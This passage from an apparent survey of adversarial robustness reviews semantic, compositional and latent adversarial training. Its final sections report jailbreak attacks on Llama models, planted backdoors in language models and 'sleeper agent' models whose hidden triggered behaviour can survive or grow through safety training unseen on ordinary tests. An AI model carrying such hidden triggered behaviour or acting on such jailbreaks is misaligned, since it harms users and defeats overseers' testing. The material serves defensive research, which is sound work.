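Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with an adversary that first rotated and shifted each image and then changed its pixels. As expected, high robust accuracy became harder to reach as the limit on pixel changes grew. The resulting models agreed with people on the label-changing images more often than models trained on pixel changes alone. But those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended model. The test also favoured the remedy somewhat, because the attack that produced the label-changing images used similar rotations and shifts.

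Another approach is to train on images altered so that their correct labels change, using the new labels. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) generated such images with Tramèr and colleagues' program and had ten people label 500 of them. The researchers tested the models on the hand-made images.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Pixel attack, up to 0.3 | Label-changing images |
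|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Pixel attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Pixel attacks, then label-changing images | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once recovered more than half of the accuracy lost on label-changing images, but reduced robustness to pixel attacks by about ten points. The human labels were essential, since the ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9% when Rauter and colleagues retrained it with labels assigned by the program.

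### Testing paraphrases and changed meanings together

The same two failures occur with language. If a picture shows a dog on a sofa, a model that matches pictures to captions should give "a dog on a sofa" and "a photo of a dog on a sofa" similar scores, and "a cat on a sofa" a lower one. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) measured both properties on 40,000 photographs with five human captions each.

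A program paraphrased each caption, mostly by adding phrases such as "In this image". It also produced false captions by replacing one word for an object, a colour or a number. For a photograph $I$ and caption $c$, let $s(I,c)$ be the model's similarity score. With $c'$ a paraphrase and $c^\dagger$ a false caption, the main measures are

$$E_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb E\,|s(I,c)-s(I,c')|,\qquad E_{\text{sens}}=\mathbb E\,[s(I,c)-s(I,c^\dagger)],$$

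together with the share of cases in which the original caption scores higher than the false one. A model that gave every caption the same score would have a perfect $E_{\text{inv}}$ of zero, but its $E_{\text{sens}}$ would also be zero.

Lee tested nine models, and the table below shows five of them. The last four columns show how often each model chose the original caption. Guessing would give 50%.

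| Model | $E_{\text{inv}}$ | $E_{\text{sens}}$ | All false captions | Object | Colour | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% | 95% | 83% | 66% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% | 96% | 89% | 76% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% | 95% | 87% | 75% |
| SigLIP base, 224 pixels | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% | 47% | 47% | 49% |
| SigLIP2 base, 224 pixels | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% | 69% | 61% | 61% |

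EVA02-CLIP had the lowest paraphrase error of all nine models and still rejected most false captions, so a model can be stable under paraphrase and remain sensitive to meaning. The CLIP models were worst at detecting wrong numbers. For CLIP ViT-B/16, a wrong number lowered the score by only 0.004 on average, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by 0.008. This model's share of correct choices fell from 86.6% to 74.7% when the program paraphrased a caption before making it false.

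Harder paraphrases, which used synonyms and rearranged sentences, raised EVA02-CLIP's error from 0.004 to 0.009, about the same as CLIP's. EVA02-CLIP's advantage over CLIP therefore holds mainly for simple changes of wording.

The SigLIP results are harder to interpret. Lee attributes them to the training loss, which scores each picture-caption pair separately, while CLIP's loss ranks captions against one another. But SigLIP models classify objects well on other benchmarks, so it is surprising that one did no better than chance when the wrong caption named a different object. An error in preparing the captions for the test could produce the same pattern. The program's rules also allow some "false" captions to be true, for example if a photograph contains both a dog and a cat.

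Lee proposed training with two penalties, one for reacting to paraphrases and one for failing to separate true captions from false ones, but did not test this. Crome already does something similar for reward models by mixing tie pairs with causal pairs.

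## Perturbations outside the set used in training

Suppose a designer trains a face recogniser to withstand tilts of up to 30° and, separately, brightness changes of up to 40%. In use, a photograph may be tilted by 45°, be both tilted and dark, or show someone with newly dyed hair. The inner search covered none of these cases, so a low worst-case loss in training does not bound the loss on them.

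### Factors nobody listed

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked face recognisers by editing attributes such as hair colour, skin tone and glasses. An image-editing network called StarGAN makes a second version of each photograph with one attribute changed. The attack then blends the two versions inside StarGAN. If $f$ holds the network's internal features for the original and $f_{\text{new}}$ those for the edited version, the blend is

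$$f^*=\beta\odot f+(1-\beta)\odot f_{\text{new}}.$$

Here $\beta$ contains one number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. A gradient search adjusts $\beta$ until the recogniser makes an error on the image that StarGAN generates from $f^*$.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues adversarially trained a network to recognise ten people, using pixel changes of up to 8/255. It classified 86.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, 46.7% under a pixel attack and 10% under the attribute attack, which is no better than guessing. The percentages fit a test set of 30 photographs, with 14 correct under the pixel attack and 3 under the attribute attack, so the exact figures are uncertain.

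In the main tests, on networks without adversarial training, the attacker had to make one person's photograph pass for a chosen other person. Changing an attribute alone achieved this for at most 0.31% of people, even with 17 attributes to choose from. The blend with a separate number for every feature succeeded almost every time. Training the recogniser on plain changes of hair colour would therefore probably not stop this attack, because it can adjust far more than the attribute it starts from.

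Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker change only the attribute settings. Their target classifier labelled celebrity faces as male or female, with 99.7% accuracy on unaltered photographs. The table shows its accuracy with settings found by gradient search and with the worst of ten random settings. Fader Networks are image-editing networks, like AttGAN.

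| Generator | Attributes the attacker can vary | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, one attribute | Glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network, three attributes | Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| AttGAN | Five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% |
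| | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

The attacks grew stronger as the attacker gained attributes, but some of the difference may come from the generators, since the one-attribute and three-attribute Fader Networks were trained separately. The AttGAN rows use the same generator, but ten random draws over five attributes did more damage than the gradient search over either five or six. The fall from 70.4% to 39.4% may therefore only mean that the second search missed fewer failures. Some edits, such as the moustache that AttGAN could add, could also change the answer that people would give.

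Joshi and colleagues proved a related bound for a linear classifier that an attacker can push in $k$ directions. Let $m$ measure how well the classifier separates the two classes, $\varepsilon$ the limit on the change to any pixel, $c$ how strongly the classifier reacts to the directions and $\sigma$ the noise in the data. As long as $m\ge kc\varepsilon$,

$$\text{error under attack}\le\exp\Big(-\frac{(m-kc\,\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

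With $m=3$, $c\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the bound is 4% for one direction and 61% for four. This is an upper limit, so it allows the error to grow with the number of attributes but does not prove that it must.

Robustness sometimes carries over to perturbations not used in training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports tests of image classifiers on twelve kinds of attack after training on only one. A model trained on perturbations with a Euclidean limit scored 84.0% on those and 89.3% on artificial snow, but 33.9% on recolouring, 7.6% on perturbations with a per-pixel limit and 5.3% on slight spatial distortions. It withstood all twelve attacks on only 0.5% of the images, compared with 13.2% for a model trained with the per-pixel limit.

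### Two listed factors at once

A model can pass separate tests on tilted photographs and on dark ones and still fail on a photograph that is both tilted and dark.

| Model | Original | Tilted | Dark | Tilted and dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

Model A loses two points for each change and can tolerate a loss of two points but not four. Model B appears perfectly invariant when each change is tested separately, but its score drops by four points when both changes occur together.

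Full counterfactual invariance would rule out both models, because tilting a picture would never change its score, whatever its brightness, so the dark photograph would keep its score when tilted. But training that changes one factor at a time, always starting from the original, never compares the dark photograph with the tilted dark one.

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that applies several edits in sequence. It uses a gradient search to set the strength of each edit and also looks for the most harmful order. Order matters because each edit works on the result of the one before. Adding 0.2 to a pixel of 0.5 and then multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.05, which the program cuts to the maximum of 1, while multiplying first gives 0.95. Six edits have 720 possible orders, so the attack keeps a table with a weight for each edit in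 each position, adjusts the weights by gradient steps and uses them to choose the order.

They also trained against this attack, a method they call generalized adversarial training (GAT), starting from a network that was already robust to pixel attacks. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet as the number of edits in the attack increases.

| Edits | Ordinary training | Pixel adversarial training | GAT |
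|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| The same four and contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| The same five and pixel noise | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

When the edits did not include pixel noise, the network trained on pixel attacks was less accurate than the ordinary one in every row. The gap was similar on CIFAR-10, where the network trained on pixel attacks reached 21.3% accuracy under all five edits and the ordinary one reached 44.2%. GAT lost much less accuracy as the edits accumulated, but adding pixel noise to the other five still removed most of its remaining accuracy.

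The order of the edits had a large effect. On CIFAR-10, a network trained by GAT with random orders scored 30.0% when all six edits were applied in a random order and 18.8% when the attack chose the order. Training with orders chosen by the attack raised the 18.8% to only 21.8%. Hsiung and colleagues also ranked the ten best CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard by their accuracy under composite attacks. This ranking's correlation with the ranking under AutoAttack was below 0.4, although ten models are too few for a precise estimate.

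### Why training on each kind of change leaves a gap

One remedy is to train on several kinds of perturbation. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) ran a separate attack of each kind on every image, then trained either on all the results or only on the one with the highest loss. Both strategies multiply the computation needed for the inner search by the number of kinds.

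On handwritten digits, separate models reached 91.4% against pixel noise and 94.6% against rotations and shifts. A single model trained on whichever was worse for each image scored 83.8% when the attacker could choose either kind and 62.6% when the attacker could mix them. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding scores for a single model were 65.7% and 56.0%.

The mixture weakened the attacks it combined. For example, when it allowed half the usual rotation and shift, it allowed only half the usual pixel noise. Tramèr and Boneh use a simple model of the data to explain why the mixture was effective. In this model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and one strong feature averages $y$. Many weak features are much noisier and average only slightly above or below zero, depending on the label. Pixel noise lowers a linear classifier's score in proportion to the size of the noise. A shift moves the strong feature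 to another position in the image, where the classifier gives it less weight.

Suppose that $y=+1$, so the strong feature is about 1, and the attacker can swap it with any of 49 weak features. The lowest of the 49 values is about −2.2 on average. Half the shifting budget puts only 24 features within reach, and the lowest of those is about −1.9 on average. The difference between the swapped values therefore shrinks only from 3.2 to 2.9, so half the budget still does about nine tenths of the damage, and the attacker can add half the pixel noise as well. By contrast, an attacker gains nothing by mixing two kinds of pixel perturbation whose effects on a linear classifier are both proportional to their size. On CIFAR-10, mixing two such kinds lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

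The same model of the data produces a conflict between the two kinds of robustness. A small perturbation of every weak feature can reverse their combined evidence about the label while hardly affecting the strong one. A shift does the opposite, hiding the strong feature among the weak ones but leaving their sum almost unchanged. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is therefore vulnerable to shifts, and one that relies on the weak features is vulnerable to pixel noise. If a shift can reach $N$ positions, Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier satisfies

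$$\tfrac12\big(\text{error under pixel noise}+\text{error under shifts}\big)\ge\tfrac12-O(1/\sqrt N).$$

For large $N$, no classifier can average much better than chance across the two attacks. Photographs contain many more kinds of evidence, so the conflict may be less severe for them.

More recent measurements still find that training against one attack can reduce robustness to another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks and measures these effects starting from a CIFAR-10 model that already resists pixel changes. The gains and losses added up to −0.355, a net loss, and training on changes such as natural corruptions often reduced robustness to pixel attacks. *S2O* (2026) reports the best accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 when the model must classify each image correctly under attacks with three different distance limits, but all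 three limit pixel changes. Accuracy on such a combined test cannot exceed accuracy on the hardest attack in it.

### Training on attributes and pixel noise together

*Robust Deep Learning Models against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that searches over changes to an attribute and pixel noise together. The attack sets the attribute, such as the angle of a picture or how broadly a person smiles, and a second network adds the noise. The classifier's loss guides gradient steps on both the attribute and an input that controls the noise. The table shows results on small grey pictures of clothing, with rotations of up to 45° and noise of up to 0.1 of the brightness range.

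| Training | Unaltered | Rotation | Pixel noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 74.5% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| Attribute-guided | 91.5% | 85.4% | 13.0% | 1.9% |
| Pixel attacks | 92.4% | 75.4% | 51.9% | 50.9% |
| Joint attack | 92.5% | 88.5% | 84.3% | 80.0% |

Gokhale and colleagues' attribute-guided training made the classifier more robust to rotation, as intended, but gave it almost no protection once pixel noise was added. Training on a joint attack that combined rotation and pixel noise protected against both.

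A simpler method, training on ordinary pixel attacks against randomly rotated pictures, gave much of the same benefit. It reached 69.8% under the joint attack, so the search over angles and the learned noise together added about ten points. The 80.0% may be too high, because the test used the same kind of attack as the training. On images of prostate tissue, the jointly trained classifier scored 63.0% under the joint attack but 62.1% under a plain pixel attack. A perfect joint search would have lowered accuracy at least as much as the plain attack, because it could have left the picture unrotated, so the search missed some failures.

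### Values beyond the trained range

Gao and colleagues also raised the noise above its level in training. They had trained a classifier to label faces as male or female while the attack varied the smile and added noise of up to 0.01.

| Noise limit in the test | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.7% | 7.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Joint training at 0.01 | 94.3% | 89.1% | 61.2% | 45.3% |

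The protection extended partly beyond the trained range. At three times the trained limit, the adversarially trained classifier was right less than half the time, but still far more often than the ordinary one. Robustness can also extend beyond the trained range of a named factor, as it did in Robey and colleagues' tests with severe snow and haze.

Protection can also stop exactly at the limit. Tramèr and Boneh looked inside a digit classifier trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and found that its first layer computed functions of the form

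$$\max\big(0,\;\alpha(x-0.3)\big),$$

where $x$ is the brightness of a pixel and $\alpha$ a positive constant. Most pixels in these images are black, with $x=0$. Noise of up to 0.3 on a black pixel produces an output of zero, so it has no effect on the rest of the network, but anything brighter passes through. The classifier scored 91.4% under the attack it was trained on. Tramèr and Boneh then limited the Euclidean size of the change to 2, which lets an attacker turn four black pixels white, and accuracy fell to 11.3%.

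That layer also made gradient attacks less effective, because its output is flat below the threshold. These attacks found few failures under the Euclidean limit, and only attacks that avoid gradients showed how weak the model was. Developers who want to know how a model behaves beyond the trained range therefore need to test larger values directly, with more than one kind of search. Training on a wider range helps only until the perturbation changes the correct label.

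### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) tries to cover changes that the designer has not listed. It adds the perturbation to a network's internal activations instead of to its input. If $h$ computes the activations at a chosen layer and $g$ turns them into an answer, training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

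The idea is that deeper layers represent an input by more abstract features. Snow or a new hair colour may change thousands of pixels but have a fairly simple effect on the activations, so a search near the original activations may find the effects of factors that nobody named. It may also reach activations that no real input could produce. People also cannot judge whether a change of size $\varepsilon$ in the activations leaves the input recognisable, as they can by looking at a picture tilted by 30°.

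In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested LAT on failures absent from its training. They first planted eight *trojans*, or backdoors, in an ImageNet classifier. These are hidden faults that make a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. Four triggers were small patches and four were natural features of photographs. They then trained the classifier further on clean images, using pixel attacks, LAT or random noise in the activations, and tested it on the triggers and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

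Casper and colleagues ran each method at several perturbation sizes, because larger perturbations usually reduce ordinary accuracy. They plotted the best combinations of ordinary and robust accuracy that each method reached, and compared the areas under the curves. LAT improved this area by 68% more than pixel training did, both for the unseen attacks and for the patch triggers. For natural triggers, its advantage was only 1.5%. In a test on classifying text, the advantages were about 1%. LAT was also harder to set up, since the results depended on the choice of layer.

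Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a target. Instead of any wrong answer, it looks for activations that make a language model produce a particular harmful answer $\tilde y$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\tilde y\big)$$

The developer then trains the model to give the harmless answer despite the perturbation. This requires examples of harmful answers, but the developer does not need to know which prompts would cause them.

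One experiment applied latent adversarial training (LAT) to five language models with planted backdoors, without using the triggers in training. A reward model scored the models' answers to prompts that contained the trigger, giving safer answers higher scores. For four of the models, the average score was between −12.9 and −4.6 at the start. Ordinary fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers raised it to between −8.7 and −1.3, and adding LAT raised it to between 0.0 and 2.8.

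The jailbreak experiments combined latent adversarial training (LAT) with perturbations of the numbers that represent each word or word fragment. One attack writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. It succeeded 48.8% of the time against Llama 3 8B, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after the combined method. The combined method also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 63.8% to 61.3%. All the language models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to much larger ones.

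*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) describes a version that needs no harmful examples. It trains the model on 66 statements about personality traits and searches for activations that would make the model respond against those traits. Every harmful request therefore tests whether the training generalises. However, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) points out a limit of all such methods. Adding a vector to the activations explores only straight-line directions close to the original activations, whereas real jailbreaks probably change them in more complicated ways.

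### When training makes a hidden fault worse

Training against one kind of change can make other faults worse. In Casper and colleagues' image tests, most versions of the classifier trained on pixel attacks became less robust to the 18 unseen attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar side effect of refusal training when they tested a jailbreak in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until it succeeds. Refusal training raised the jailbreak's success rate against Llama 3 8B from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the combined method with LAT lowered it to 3.3%.

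Backdoors can become stronger in the same way. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama 2 7B and then trained it on 10,000 desirable examples that contained no triggers. Training with random noise, adversarial changes to the word representations or LAT strengthened the backdoors in some runs. LAT was better than adversarial training at removing the same backdoors with one dataset and worse with another. Both papers cite a similar result by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who built a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training could strengthen that behaviour.

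When the training data never contain the trigger, the loss does not directly penalise the model's response to it. Further training may therefore weaken or strengthen that response, and the developer cannot tell which without knowing the trigger. In the fifth of Sheshadri and colleagues' backdoored models, ordinary fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor. On prompts without the trigger, the same fine-tuning raised the model's average safety score from 2.6 to 3.6, so a test on ordinary prompts would have shown only an improvement.
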